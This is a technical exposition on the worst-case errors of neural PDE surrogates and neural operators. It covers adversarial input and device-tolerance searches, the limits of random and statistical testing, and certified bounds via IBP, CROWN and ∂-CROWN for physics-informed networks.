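An attacker who can change only one input does best when $d_{\text{eff}}$ is small. The overall sensitivity is $S = \big(\sum_i s_i^2\big)^{1/2}$, and the most sensitive input has an $s_i$ of at least $S/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$. This lower bound is half of $S$ when $d_{\text{eff}} = 4$, but only 18% of $S$ when $d_{\text{eff}} = 32$.

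The team measured the size of the sensitivity by the mean of the $s_i$. The last column below follows from the other two, since $S$ equals 102 times the mean divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$.

| Network | $d_{\text{eff}}$ | Mean $s_i$ | Overall sensitivity $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 |

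On their account, POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is extremely concentrated in a few inputs but too low for an attack to do great damage. The 32 fixed shapes limit the damage further. S-DeepONet is the easiest to attack because its sensitivity is both high enough and concentrated enough. MIMONet and NOMAD are highly sensitive, but their sensitivity is spread over so many inputs that an attacker has to change several together.

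POD-DeepONet's figures barely rise when the attacker may change more inputs, because its sensitivity is concentrated in one input. Once the search has changed that input, changing the others has almost no effect. This isn't necessarily a strength, because a network that ignores the heat flux would also miss any real effect it has.

The second factor is less convincing. A mean over 102 inputs will be low for any network that responds to only one of them, however strongly. The overall sensitivities of the four networks differ by a factor of only about 1.4, which is too little to explain why changing three inputs succeeded in 94.5% of cases on S-DeepONet and 25.2% on POD-DeepONet. A more likely explanation is that sensitivities measured for tiny changes don't describe S-DeepONet's response to large spikes. At the ends of the wall, the replacements changed the inputs by one to three standard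 deviations. The recurrent network reads those positions last, so they have the most direct effect on the final state from which it computes the whole output.

### Attacks that rerun the solver

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) compared attacked predictions with recomputed solutions, this time for the Burgers equation. They trained a standard DeepONet on smooth initial velocities and attacked it by adding a single bump to the initial velocity. The attack raised the network's error 3.7-fold, from 3.27% to 12.15%. This is a real error because it was measured against the solution recomputed for the changed input. But the perturbation was not small, since the bump could be as tall as 30% to 60% of a typical initial velocity's peak and covered about 30% of the domain. The training inputs also contained no such bumps.

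*Beyond Uniform Sampling* also makes a much stronger claim about the heat-exchanger results, that networks with clean errors below $10^{-5}$ became worse by five orders of magnitude. The original paper does not support this. Its clean errors are all above 1%, and the largest factor it reports is 42, which is less than two orders of magnitude.

Sun attacked Fourier neural operators for three equations and judged every attack by $D_{\text{new}}$, the distance from the solution recomputed for the perturbed input. In the Burgers test, the attacker perturbs the initial velocity, which runs from 0 to 1. In the Darcy test, each cell of the ground has a permeability of either 3 or 12, and the attacker may switch a limited number of cells. In the Navier–Stokes test, the attacker perturbs the initial vorticity, which is the local spin of the fluid. The solver then computes the start of the flow, the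 network predicts the rest, and Sun measures the error in the last predicted frame.

For one Navier–Stokes input, the attack raised the error by a factor of about 7.6, from 34.82 to 263.9. These numbers appear to be square roots of sums of squared errors over a 256 × 256 grid. If so, the typical error at one point rose from 0.14 to 1.03. An error of 1.03 is large for this flow, since the forcing can add at most about 2.8 to the vorticity at any point over the whole simulation.

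Sun also compared attacks that maximized different objectives. The columns in this table differ only in the objective, and every entry is an average value of $D_{\text{new}}$, taken over 50 inputs for Burgers and 20 for the others.

| Equation | Allowed change | Attack on $D_{\text{own}}$ | Attack on $D_{\text{old}}$ | Attack on $D_{\text{new}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | norm 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
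| Burgers | norm 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy | 100 cells | 0.0254 | 0.0256 | 0.0307 |
| Darcy | 875 cells | 0.0288 | 0.0309 | 0.0771 |
| Navier–Stokes | norm 8 | 65.0 | 59.6 | 126.8 |
| Navier–Stokes | norm 64 | 190.8 | 88.6 | 324.6 |

The attack on $D_{\text{own}}$ is the kind Roy and colleagues used on the heat exchanger. For Burgers, the error stayed at about 0.10 even when the attack was allowed an eight times larger change, presumably because it was finding changes that moved the network's output and the true solution together. Maximizing $D_{\text{new}}$ instead produced an error seven times as large on the same budget. The attack on $D_{\text{own}}$ did better on Navier–Stokes, where with the largest budget it reached more than half the error found by the attack on $D_{\text{new}}$.

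For Darcy flow, Sun also searched for inputs on which the network's output had a large residual. The true error stayed at about 0.0245 whether the attacker could switch 100 or 875 cells.

If the Burgers norms are also sums over the grid, which has 1,024 points, the largest budget corresponds to a typical change of 0.03 at each point, or 3% of the input's range, and the resulting error is about 0.02 at each point. This small perturbation multiplies the error, but the error remains modest.

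The Darcy changes are bigger. Switching 875 cells, about 12% of an 85 × 85 grid, roughly triples the error, and each switch changes the permeability by a factor of four.

For Navier–Stokes, the smallest budget in the table is a typical change of 0.03 in the initial vorticity, and the average error under attack is about 0.5, roughly sixteen times the perturbation. But Sun's formula for generating the initial vorticity, taken at face value, implies typical values of only about 0.05, so a change of 0.03 would be a large fraction of the input. For Burgers, the error was smaller than the perturbation at every budget except the smallest. Part of the difference must come from the equations. At such a low viscosity, small differences in a fluid's initial state can grow as it moves, and a network has to reproduce that growth accurately to stay close to the true solution.

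Even the strongest of these attacks gives only a lower bound on the worst error. With the largest Navier–Stokes budget, a variant that ignored part of the solver's derivative reached a higher average error than the full method. The heat-exchanger attacks have the same limitation. On NOMAD with ten inputs changed, Roy and colleagues' main method succeeded in 66% of cases, while a search that follows the network's derivatives succeeded in 82%. More thorough searches are slow when each step requires a solver. Sun's 50-step attack on a single Navier–Stokes input took about seven minutes.

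For Burgers and Navier–Stokes, the perturbations that maximized $D_{\text{new}}$ varied visibly faster than those that maximized the other objectives. Sun's explanation is that the network and the solver can respond similarly to the changes that move the solution most, so those responses largely cancel in the error. Their responses to fine ripples are less alike. The training inputs for these two equations were smooth random functions, so the networks had little chance to learn how such ripples affect the solution. The heat-flux spikes and velocity bumps were also unlike anything in the training data. A low average error on test inputs that resemble the training inputs therefore does little to rule out any of these failures.

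## Why can testing miss the worst case?

Every error in the attacks above came from an input that somebody tried. A test can cover only finitely many inputs, and the worst one may not be among them. More testing sometimes solves the problem, but it doesn't help when the added inputs all fall where the network happens to be right.

### A bad region can be very small

More testing did help with the diffusion-sorption PINN. The estimated maximum squared residual rose from 0.0011 with 10,000 random points to 21.09 with a million, equivalent to a rise in the residual from 0.033 to 4.6. Eiras and colleagues also certified an upper bound of 21.34 on the squared residual by repeatedly splitting the domain and bounding each piece. The million-point test therefore came within about 1% of the worst case, which the smaller test had missed.

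Suppose the residual is large on a fraction $p$ of the domain. A random point misses this region with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent points all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If the region where the error is largest fills 1/100,000 of the domain, 10,000 test points drawn uniformly at random will all miss it with probability $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%. A million points will all miss it with probability $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%.

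We can also use this calculation in reverse to estimate the size of the bad region. If it filled more than about 1/3,300 of the domain, 10,000 points would hit it at least 95% of the time. If it filled less than about 1/20,000,000, a million points would miss it at least 95% of the time. The true size is probably between the two.

The smaller sample of residuals did not reveal the problem, but a comparison with a numerical solution did. This network's mean solution error was 0.099, compared with at most 0.0079 for the other three networks in the study.

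The points in this test have only two coordinates, time and position. Small regions are much easier to miss when a test also varies the problem's inputs. A region that covers a tenth of the range of each of five independent inputs fills 1/100,000 of the whole set. With ten inputs, it fills one ten-billionth, and even a million random samples will almost certainly miss it.

### Right at every training point and wrong in between

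A network can also be wrong almost everywhere and still pass a test if the test uses the training points. Mukherjee and colleagues give an example where the equation is $f(x) = 0$ on the interval from 0 to 1 and the training points are $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. Their function $f_n$ is zero at each of these points, rises to 1 within a distance of $2^{-n}$, stays there, and drops back to zero just before the next point.

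For $n = 10$, each climb and each drop takes up 1/1,024 of the interval, so the function equals 1 on 98% of it. The training error is exactly zero, but the largest error is 1. More training points make this worse, since for $n = 20$ the function equals 1 on 99.996% of the interval.

The same construction works for the loaded string. Suppose a network's residual is $f_{10}$ and its output is zero at both pegs. This residual acts like a load of 1 almost everywhere, so the error at the middle is about 1/8. Under a uniform load of 1, the network would have a training loss of zero but predict about twice the true sag.

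This failure is easy to catch by testing the residual at points that the training program didn't use, because a single new random point has a 98% chance of landing where $f_{10}$ equals 1.

The function $f_{10}$ must also be steep, with a slope of 1,024. Mukherjee and colleagues exclude such functions by adding a penalty to the training loss when a bound on the network's slope exceeds a chosen cap. A slope bound can also turn a finite test into a guarantee. If the residual is at most 0.01 at test points spaced 0.001 apart, and its slope never exceeds 10, then it is at most 0.015 everywhere, because no position is more than 0.0005 from a test point.

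### Two inputs that agree on the grid

Neural operators have a further problem, because their inputs are functions and a computer usually stores only the values at grid points. Hsiang and colleagues construct two inputs that agree at all 8 points of a grid but produce different outputs. The inputs are $a(x)$ and $a(x) + r(x)$, where

$$a(x) = \sin(2\pi x), \qquad r(x) = 0.1 - 0.1\cos(16\pi x).$$

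At the grid points $x = 0, 1/8, 2/8, \dots, 7/8$, the cosine equals 1, so $r$ is zero. Halfway between them the cosine equals −1 and $r$ reaches 0.2.

The operator in the example is a single Fourier layer that leaves the constant part of its input unchanged, halves waves that complete one cycle across the domain, and removes all faster waves. It turns $a$ into $\tfrac12\sin(2\pi x)$. The perturbation $r$ is a constant 0.1 plus a wave with eight cycles. The operator keeps the constant and removes the wave, so the output rises by 0.1 at every position.

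This change leaves all eight grid values the same, so any program that works from those values gives the same answer for both inputs. An attack that changes only grid values can't find $r$, and neither can a verifier that works on the grid. The verifier would report, with a valid proof, that the output doesn't change at all, but that proof is about the 8-point version of the network, which is a different function from the continuous operator.

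A 16-point grid would reveal this perturbation, because half of its points lie where $r = 0.2$. But replacing $16\pi$ with $32\pi$ gives another perturbation that the 16-point grid can't detect.

If the deployed network reads only eight values, its output doesn't change, but the true solution does. On the string, adding $r$ to the load increases the sag at the middle by 0.0125. A network that gives the same answer for both loads must be wrong by at least 0.00625 on one of them, however well it was trained. A slope limit like the one in the string certificate restricts such hidden perturbations. A perturbation that has a slope of at most 5 and is zero at points 1/8 apart can still reach about 0.31 between them, but only 0.0025 if the points are 1/1,000 apart.

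### Random devices against a targeted search

In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much random testing underestimates the worst case for 120 networks. They used clean inputs and perturbed the hardware.

The networks are Fourier neural operators whose four Fourier layers run on simulated optics. In each layer, a lens turns a light field into its frequencies, a mask weights each frequency, and a second lens turns the result back into a field. The rest of the network runs as ordinary digital code. A real device would never match its design exactly, so the simulator has eight adjustable imperfections, or "knobs", per layer. These include a shift of the mask by up to 0.3 pixels in each direction, defocus, tilt, and blurring between neighbouring mask pixels. The four layers have 32 knobs in total, each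 with a tolerance range, and a device counts as acceptable if all 32 are within their ranges.

The team trained 30 networks for each of four problems: Darcy flow, Navier–Stokes, flow in a box with a moving lid, and a heat exchanger. For each network, they drew 1,000 random devices from the tolerance ranges. They then searched for a bad device using several methods, including gradient ascent through the simulator and evolutionary algorithms that need only the error values.

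For each of the 120 networks, the search found an acceptable device with a larger error than any of the 1,000 random ones. Its error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest random error, with a median of 1.63. The comparison slightly favoured random testing, because the search chose its device using 64 test inputs and was then scored on others, while the random maximum came directly from the scoring inputs.

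The search also had a larger budget than random sampling, at 16,256 error evaluations. But for the 24 networks where random sampling had the same budget, the search still found errors 1.21 to 2.26 times as large. For one network per problem, random sampling continued to 100,000 devices. The entries are relative $L^2$ errors, averaged over the 64 inputs used in the search.

| Problem | Worst of 1,000 random devices | Worst of 10,000 | Worst of 100,000 | Search |
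|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 3.03% | 3.27% | 3.41% | 5.41% |
| Navier–Stokes | 16.7% | 17.4% | 17.9% | 26.2% |
| Moving lid | 1.28% | 1.39% | 1.72% | 2.54% |
| Heat exchanger | 0.526% | 0.587% | 0.599% | 1.27% |

For the heat exchanger, testing a hundred times as many random devices raised the largest error found by only 14%, while the search more than doubled it.

Roy and colleagues offer a rough explanation. Suppose that each knob adds its own contribution to the error, and that all $D$ knobs matter equally. In the worst device, every knob sits at its bad end and the contributions all add up. In a random device, some knobs increase the error while others reduce it, so they largely cancel. The worst device then exceeds the average error by roughly

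$$\sqrt{\frac{3D}{2\ln N}}$$

times as much as the worst of $N$ random devices does. With 32 knobs, this factor is 2.64 for 1,000 devices. Because it depends on the logarithm of $N$, bringing it down to 2 takes about 160,000 devices, and 1.5 takes nearly two billion. The observed factors for networks trained on random devices ranged from 2.0 to 5.4, so the formula explains the slow progress of random testing better than it predicts the size of the gap.

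Random testing can miss the worst case by much more when there are many more variables. In an experiment with an earlier version of the simulator, the team allowed small errors in each of 2.88 million mask values. Twenty random draws raised the network's error from 2.01% to at most 2.10%, but a gradient search within the same limits raised it to 48.9%. The team acknowledges that manufacturing is very unlikely to produce such a coordinated pattern by accident. Errors in a few dozen alignment settings are a more plausible concern.

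### The worst device can look like a good one

In this study, testing only the most degraded device to save effort would often have missed the worst case. For many networks trained on random devices, the worst masks the search found had almost perfect alignment and the least blurring between pixels, though also the weakest contrast. For Navier–Stokes and the heat exchanger, every one of these networks did worse on the device at the centre of the tolerance ranges than on the average random device. This may be because the networks had adapted to the imperfections in their training data. The study did not include an experiment to separate the effects of sharpness and alignment.

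Average error was also a poor guide to how tight the tolerances need to be. Widening all the ranges from 0.25 to 2 times their standard size raised the average error by a factor of 1.04 to 1.75, depending on the network, but raised the error found by search by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1.

Extra training can reduce the gap somewhat. Some networks were trained further with devices found by a short gradient search in half of the batches. When tested by search, their errors were on average 13% to 44% lower, depending on the problem, than those of networks given extra training on random devices alone. But the search still found worse devices for them than random testing did.

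The team tested only simulated devices, and the tolerance ranges are representative values, not measurements. The team also held a separate set of small fixed manufacturing errors constant during the main comparison. When they redrew these errors, the setting found by search still had a higher average error than the worst of 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 networks.

### A certificate that becomes useless within the tolerances

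The team also tried to compute an upper bound on the worst error. They used a Taylor model, which replaces a complicated function with a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain the difference between the two. For each layer, they expanded the mask to second order in the knobs and bounded the remaining terms with interval arithmetic. They then worked out how much the later layers could amplify each part of the change.

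These results are for a Darcy network, averaged over ten test inputs. A scale of 1 means the full tolerance ranges, and 0.01 means ranges a hundred times narrower.

| Scale of the tolerance ranges | Largest error found | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.400% | 2.416% |
| 0.005 | 2.410% | 2.578% |
| 0.01 | 2.424% | 4.915% |
| 0.03 | 2.478% | 316% |
| 0.1 | 2.679% | 13,100% |
| 1 | 6.719% | 4,050,000,000% |

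The bound is excellent at a scale of 0.005, where the mask can shift by at most 0.0015 pixels. At 0.03 it is already useless, and for the full ranges it is 600 million times the largest known error. The true worst error could be anywhere between the largest known error and the bound.

Verifiers often tighten a loose bound by splitting the set of cases into smaller pieces and bounding each one. That is infeasible here if the pieces have to be small in every direction. Covering the full ranges with pieces of scale 0.005 would take 200 pieces per knob, or $200^{32} \approx 4 \times 10^{73}$ pieces for all 32 knobs.

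The bound may grow so quickly because the network responds very nonlinearly to the knobs, or because the method overestimates the change at each step, for example by adding up changes that would cancel in a later layer. Roy and colleagues couldn't separate these effects. The calculation also assumes exact arithmetic. When they allowed for an error of 0.00001 in each mask entry, the bound at the smallest scale rose from 2.416% to 4.122%.

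### What statistical guarantees add

Random testing can show that large errors are rare, but it can't bound the worst error. If none of 1,000 independent random devices reaches a given error, then with 95% confidence at most 0.37% of all devices do. With 100,000 devices, the figure falls to 0.0037%. These limits no longer apply if a factory produces a different mixture of devices from the one the test samples.

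Nuclear safety analysts use a similar guarantee, derived by the statistician Samuel Wilks. The largest of 59 independent random results exceeds the 95th percentile with probability $1 - 0.95^{59}$, or about 95%. An analyst can therefore run 59 cases and check that the largest result stays within the limit.

For the heat exchanger, Roy and colleagues applied the Wilks test to the predicted average pressure, with an illustrative error limit of 1%. Eleven of the networks passed, with largest errors of 0.29% to 0.59% among 59 devices, and none of their 1,000 random devices exceeded the limit. But the search found acceptable devices with errors of 1.01% to 1.76%. The test hadn't failed, because it doesn't limit the error on the worst 5% of devices.

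Fitting a curve to the largest sampled errors and extending it can underestimate the worst case. The team tried this with the 100,000 random devices. For the Navier–Stokes network, the fitted curve implied a maximum error of 21.6%, but the search had already found a device with an error of 26.2%.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives error limits for a network's predictions on new inputs. In its simplest form, the user solves a set of calibration problems with the reference solver, computes the network's error on each one, and sorts the errors. With 99 calibration problems, the 90th smallest error is a 90% limit. If the new problem comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the limit at least 90% of the time.

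This works for any network and any equation, provided the problems are *exchangeable*, which means that the new problem could have swapped places with any calibration problem without changing the probabilities. For a neural operator, we also have to choose how to measure the error. If we use the largest error on the output grid, the limit applies to every grid point. Some versions guarantee only that the error is within the limit at most grid points.

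Kobayashi and colleagues combined conformal prediction with neural operators for virtual sensing, in which a model estimates quantities that sensors don't measure directly. Roy and colleagues took their moving-lid data from that work.

The 90% is an average over problems, so the network can still fail on every problem in some group. Suppose its error is 0.001 on the 95% of loads that are smooth and 1 on the 5% that have spikes. A 90% limit will almost always come out at 0.001, which is correct for the smooth loads but too low by a factor of a thousand for every load with a spike. An attacker would always choose a load with a spike. That choice also breaks exchangeability, because the attacker didn't draw the load at random from the same source as the calibration problems. The statistical intervals in the heart-catheter example failed for the same reason, although there was no attacker.

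Raising the level from 90% to 99.99% leaves fewer problems without an error bound, but it requires at least 9,999 calibration problems. If each simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes, as those for the heat exchanger did, running them one after another would take between 10 and 21 months. Even then, the error on one problem in 10,000 could be arbitrarily large.

#### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, a method from image classification, covers every perturbation up to a given size. The user runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the outputs. The average changes gradually with the input, even if the original network is erratic.

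Take one output number, scaled so that it always lies between 0 and 1, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every grid value of the input. Let $p$ be the exact average output. If someone now changes the input by $\delta$, and the square root of the sum of its squared grid values is at most $s$, then the new average lies between

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - s/\sigma\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + s/\sigma\big),$$

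where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. For $p = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1\sigma$, the average stays between 0.46 and 0.54. In practice the user estimates $p$ from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level such as 99.9%. That level refers to the estimate of $p$, and the bound still covers all perturbations of the stated size.

PDE solvers pose two difficulties. First, the noise must be much larger than the perturbation, especially on finer grids. A change of 0.001 at each of 64 grid points gives $s = 0.008$, so the bound above needs $\sigma = 0.08$. With 1,024 points, the same change at each point gives $s = 0.032$, and the noise must be four times stronger. Second, for a nonlinear equation, the average solution over many noisy loads can be quite different from the true solution. For a linear equation such as the string, that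 average is the solution for the original load, so the noise adds no error to a perfect surrogate.

The other difficulty is that smoothing bounds only how much the averaged network's output changes. It can provide the middle term of the three-term bound, but the other two terms require other methods.

### What a failed search shows

When an attack finds nothing, we learn only that a particular method with a particular budget and objective found nothing.

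The optical study also searched a smaller set of devices, in which all four layers shared the same pixel blurring and contrast. This reduced the number of parameters from 32 to 26. Every device in the smaller set also belongs to the larger one, so the worst error in the larger set must be at least as high. Yet for 12 of 24 networks, the search of the smaller set found a higher error than the search of the larger set. The differences were at most 1.2%, but they prove that the original search missed a worse device in those 12 cases.

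The choice of which error the search maximizes matters more. For one heat-exchanger network, a search found the device with the largest error over the whole field, but that device's error in average pressure was modest, and 297 of the 1,000 random devices had one at least as large. A new search that maximized the error in average pressure found one more than five times as large. Someone who cared about average pressure but relied on the first search would have badly underestimated the risk.

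A search can also fail because of how the software computes derivatives. In this simulator, the derivative with respect to a mask shift is zero when the shift is zero, so a gradient search that starts there does not move the mask, however much damage a larger shift would do. Roy and colleagues noticed this in an early version and started their later searches from a small nonzero shift.

Testing every item on a finite list may still miss the worst case. When all four layers shared all eight knobs, the 256 devices with every knob at one end of its range could all be tested. In 12 of 18 networks, the search found a worse device that was not among those 256.

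## How can a verifier bound how badly a network violates its equation?

A verifier can cover the points between the samples by computing with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. For a PINN, it has to bound the residual, which contains derivatives of the network. The basic techniques come from work on image classifiers and bound only a network's output, so they are the easiest place to start.

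### Interval bound propagation

Take a network with one input, $0 \le x \le 1$, and two neurons:

$$v(x) = \tanh(2x) - \tanh(x).$$

Many PINNs use tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, as their activation function. The output of this network is 0 at $x = 0$, rises to about 0.300 near $x = 0.53$ and falls to 0.202 at $x = 1$.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper limit through each operation in turn. Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, $2x$ lies between 0 and 2. The first neuron therefore lies between 0 and 0.964, and the second between 0 and 0.762. Their difference is smallest when the first is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, and largest in the opposite case, so IBP gives

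$$-0.762 \le v(x) \le 0.964.$$

This is sound, but it is nearly six times as wide as the true range. The extra width comes from subtracting the two neurons' intervals. The output could reach 0.964 only if $x$ were 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second. IBP includes this impossible case because the intervals don't record that both neurons receive the same $x$.

### CROWN

CROWN keeps $x$ in the calculation by enclosing each curve between two straight lines. For positive inputs tanh bends downwards, so the chord joining two points of the curve lies below it and any tangent lies above it. With the tangents drawn at the middle of each neuron's input range,

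$$0.964x \le \tanh(2x) \le 0.342 + 0.840x, \qquad 0.762x \le \tanh(x) \le 0.069 + 0.786x.$$

An upper bound on $v$ takes the upper line for the first neuron and subtracts the lower line for the second:

$$v(x) \le 0.342 + 0.840x - 0.762x = 0.342 + 0.078x \le 0.420.$$

Similarly, $v(x) \ge 0.178x - 0.069 \ge -0.069$. The CROWN interval, $[-0.069, 0.420]$, is about 3.5 times narrower than the IBP interval because most of the dependence on $x$ cancels before we insert the worst value of $x$.

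If a neuron's input range includes zero, where tanh switches from bending upwards to bending downwards, the chord may cross the curve. CROWN then uses tangents that pass through the opposite endpoint. Otherwise, the choice of tangent is free, and a variant called α-CROWN searches for the tangents that give the tightest final bound. In the example, moving the first neuron's tangent point from $2x = 1$ to $2x \approx 1.06$ lowers the upper bound from 0.420 to 0.382.

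In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, which is a linear function of the last layer's neurons. It replaces each neuron by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of that neuron's coefficient, and gets a linear function of the previous layer. It repeats this until only the network's inputs are left. A linear function over a box is largest at a corner, so its maximum is easy to compute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) compares this backward pass to the one that computes gradients during training and says the two take about the same time.

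But CROWN needs the range of a neuron's input before it can draw the lines for that neuron. For the first layer, this range follows from the input box. Later layers need extra backward passes, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of layers. The verifier in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) gets initial ranges from IBP and refines them with CROWN. It also offers a variant, CROWN-IBP, which skips the refinement and so runs faster but gives looser bounds.

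The choice of method can decide whether a proof succeeds. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) tried to prove 30 properties of a network that recognises handwritten digits. IBP proved none of them, CROWN proved 6, and a separate α-CROWN program proved 13.

### Splitting the domain

Cutting the domain into pieces and bounding each one separately tightens both methods. The upper bound for the whole domain is then the highest upper bound of any piece, and the lower bound is the lowest lower bound. These are the results for the two-neuron network, whose true range is 0 to 0.300:

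| Method | Whole interval | 2 equal pieces | 10 equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.762 to 0.964 | −0.462 to 0.762 | −0.100 to 0.382 |
| CROWN | −0.069 to 0.420 | −0.010 to 0.393 | −0.0001 to 0.303 |

The excess in the IBP bound shrinks in proportion to the width of the pieces. The gap between a smooth curve and its enclosing lines shrinks with the square of the width, so each split tightens CROWN's bound much more than IBP's. IBP would need roughly 300 pieces to match the upper bound that CROWN reaches with ten.

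A verifier can split the problem by the state of individual neurons as well as by input. β-CROWN, one of the variants listed in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), does this. Most PINNs have only a few inputs but hundreds of neurons, so splitting the input is the natural choice.

### Three conditions for a PINN

∂-CROWN, the method of Eiras and colleagues, extends CROWN from a network's output to its residual. One of their test cases is the Burgers equation with initial velocity $-\sin(\pi x)$ and zero velocity at both ends:

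$$u_t + u\,u_x - \nu u_{xx} = 0, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1, \quad 0 \le t \le 1, \quad \nu = 0.01/\pi.$$

The subscripts denote derivatives with respect to time and position. If a PINN returns $v(t,x)$, its residual is $r = v_t + v\,v_x - \nu v_{xx}$, and the certificate has to establish three inequalities:

1. At the start, $|v(0,x) + \sin(\pi x)|^2 \le \delta_0$ for every $x$.
2. At the ends, $|v(t,-1)|^2 \le \delta_b$ and $|v(t,1)|^2 \le \delta_b$ for every $t$.
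3. In the whole domain, $|r(t,x)|^2 \le \varepsilon$ for every $t$ and $x$.

The user chooses the tolerances $\delta_0$, $\delta_b$ and $\varepsilon$. For Burgers' equation, ordinary CROWN can handle the first two conditions once the sine is also bounded above and below by lines. The third condition requires bounds on the network's derivatives, as do boundary conditions that involve a derivative.

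### Derivatives, layer by layer

Layer $k$ of the network computes $y^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}$ and then $z^{(k)} = \sigma(y^{(k)})$, where $\sigma$ is tanh. Let $D$ stand for differentiation with respect to $x$. The chain rule gives

$$Dz^{(k)} = \sigma'(y^{(k)}) \cdot W^{(k)} Dz^{(k-1)},$$

$$D^2z^{(k)} = \sigma''(y^{(k)}) \cdot \big(W^{(k)} Dz^{(k-1)}\big)^2 + \sigma'(y^{(k)}) \cdot W^{(k)} D^2z^{(k-1)},$$

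where the dots and the square apply entry by entry. At the input, $Dz^{(0)}$ is 1 for $x$ and 0 for $t$, and $D^2z^{(0)}$ is zero. The output weights combine the last layer's derivatives into $v_x$ and $v_{xx}$.

For the two-neuron network, these rules give $v'' = 4\sigma''(2x) - \sigma''(x)$. Differentiating twice turns the weight of 2 into a factor of 4. Such factors multiply from layer to layer, which helps explain why residual bounds are usually much looser than output bounds.

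The derivatives are outputs of a larger network, which has the same weights but also uses $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ as activation functions. A verifier can therefore bound the derivatives as CROWN bounds $v$, if it can enclose $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$ between lines and handle the products.

**Enclosing $\sigma'$ and $\sigma''$.** The function $\sigma'(y) = 1 - \tanh^2 y$ is a hump with its peak at zero. It bends downwards between about −0.66 and 0.66 and upwards outside that range. If a neuron's input stays within one of these three regions, a chord and a tangent are enough. For example, between 0 and 0.6,

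$$1 - 0.481y \le \sigma'(y) \le 1.076 - 0.533y.$$

If the range extends into a neighbouring region, ∂-CROWN uses tangents through the opposite endpoints, as CROWN does for tanh. If the range spans the whole hump, the upper line is a weighted average of two tangents, which is valid because each tangent is itself an upper bound. There are six cases. $\sigma''$ has a peak and a trough, so it has four regions and ten cases.

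Handling the full set of cases tightened the bound on the squared Burgers residual. After 10,000 seconds, a simpler enclosure that fell back on constants in the difficult cases gave a bound of 434, while the full enclosure gave 13.0.

**Products.** The recursion multiplies $\sigma'$ by derivatives from the layer before, and the equation itself multiplies $v$ by $v_x$. A product of two varying quantities isn't linear, so CROWN's lines don't apply directly. ∂-CROWN uses *McCormick envelopes*, which are linear bounds on a product. Suppose that $w$ lies between 0 and 1 and $p$ lies between 1 and 3. Then $w$ and $p - 1$ are both non-negative, and so is their product. Multiplying out $w(p-1) \ge 0$ gives $wp \ge w$. Doing the same at the other corners of the rectangle gives four bounds:

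$$wp \ge w, \qquad wp \ge p + 3w - 3, \qquad wp \le 3w, \qquad wp \le p + w - 1.$$

At the centre, where $w = 0.5$ and $p = 2$, the product is 1 and the bounds are 0.5 and 1.5. Each bound differs from the true product by at most a quarter of the two ranges' widths multiplied together, which here is $1 \times 2 / 4 = 0.5$. Halving both widths cuts this maximum to 0.125.

Interval arithmetic would give a product between 0 and 3 and discard $w$ and $p$. The envelope keeps them, so later terms can still cancel. This cancellation matters for Burgers' equation because $u_t$ and $u\,u_x$ largely cancel in the true solution wherever the viscous term is small.

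**Reusing earlier bounds.** The recursion needs $\sigma'(y^{(k)})$ in every layer, and $y^{(k)}$ depends on all the layers before it. Tracing each $y^{(k)}$ back to the input would repeat much of the work. ∂-CROWN first runs CROWN on the network itself and saves the linear upper and lower bounds on each $y^{(k)}$. It then uses these saved bounds wherever the derivative calculation needs them. The work for each derivative bound therefore grows linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically, but reusing the saved bounds makes the derivative bounds somewhat looser.

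For a rectangle of times and positions, the verifier computes two linear functions of $t$ and $x$ that bound the residual from below and above. Each function takes its extreme values at corners of the rectangle.

### Greedy branching

This bound is far too loose to be useful over the whole domain, so ∂-CROWN splits the domain into pieces. It first estimates the residual's true extremes by sampling. Then it repeatedly takes the piece whose certified bound lies furthest beyond those estimates, cuts it into four and bounds each part. When the budget runs out, the highest upper bound among the remaining pieces is the certificate.

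The samples only determine where to split the domain. Poor samples can waste time, but the final bound is still sound because the pieces always cover all of it.

For Burgers, equal splitting gave a bound of 151 on the squared residual in about 10,000 seconds, compared with 13.0 for greedy splitting.

### Results for four equations

Eiras and colleagues certified PINNs for four equations: the Burgers equation, the diffusion-sorption equation, a nonlinear Schrödinger equation from quantum mechanics, and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how an alloy separates into phases. The networks had five to eight hidden layers with 20 to 100 neurons each. The verifier ran on the processor of a MacBook Pro and made two million splits for each residual bound.

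The original results are squared residuals. The last column converts them to the size of the residual itself.

| Equation | Squared residual, largest of a million samples | Squared residual, certified bound | Run time | Largest residual lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3.2 days | 0.134 and 0.321 |
| Schrödinger | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 days | 0.028 and 0.075 |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days | 3.280 and 3.292 |
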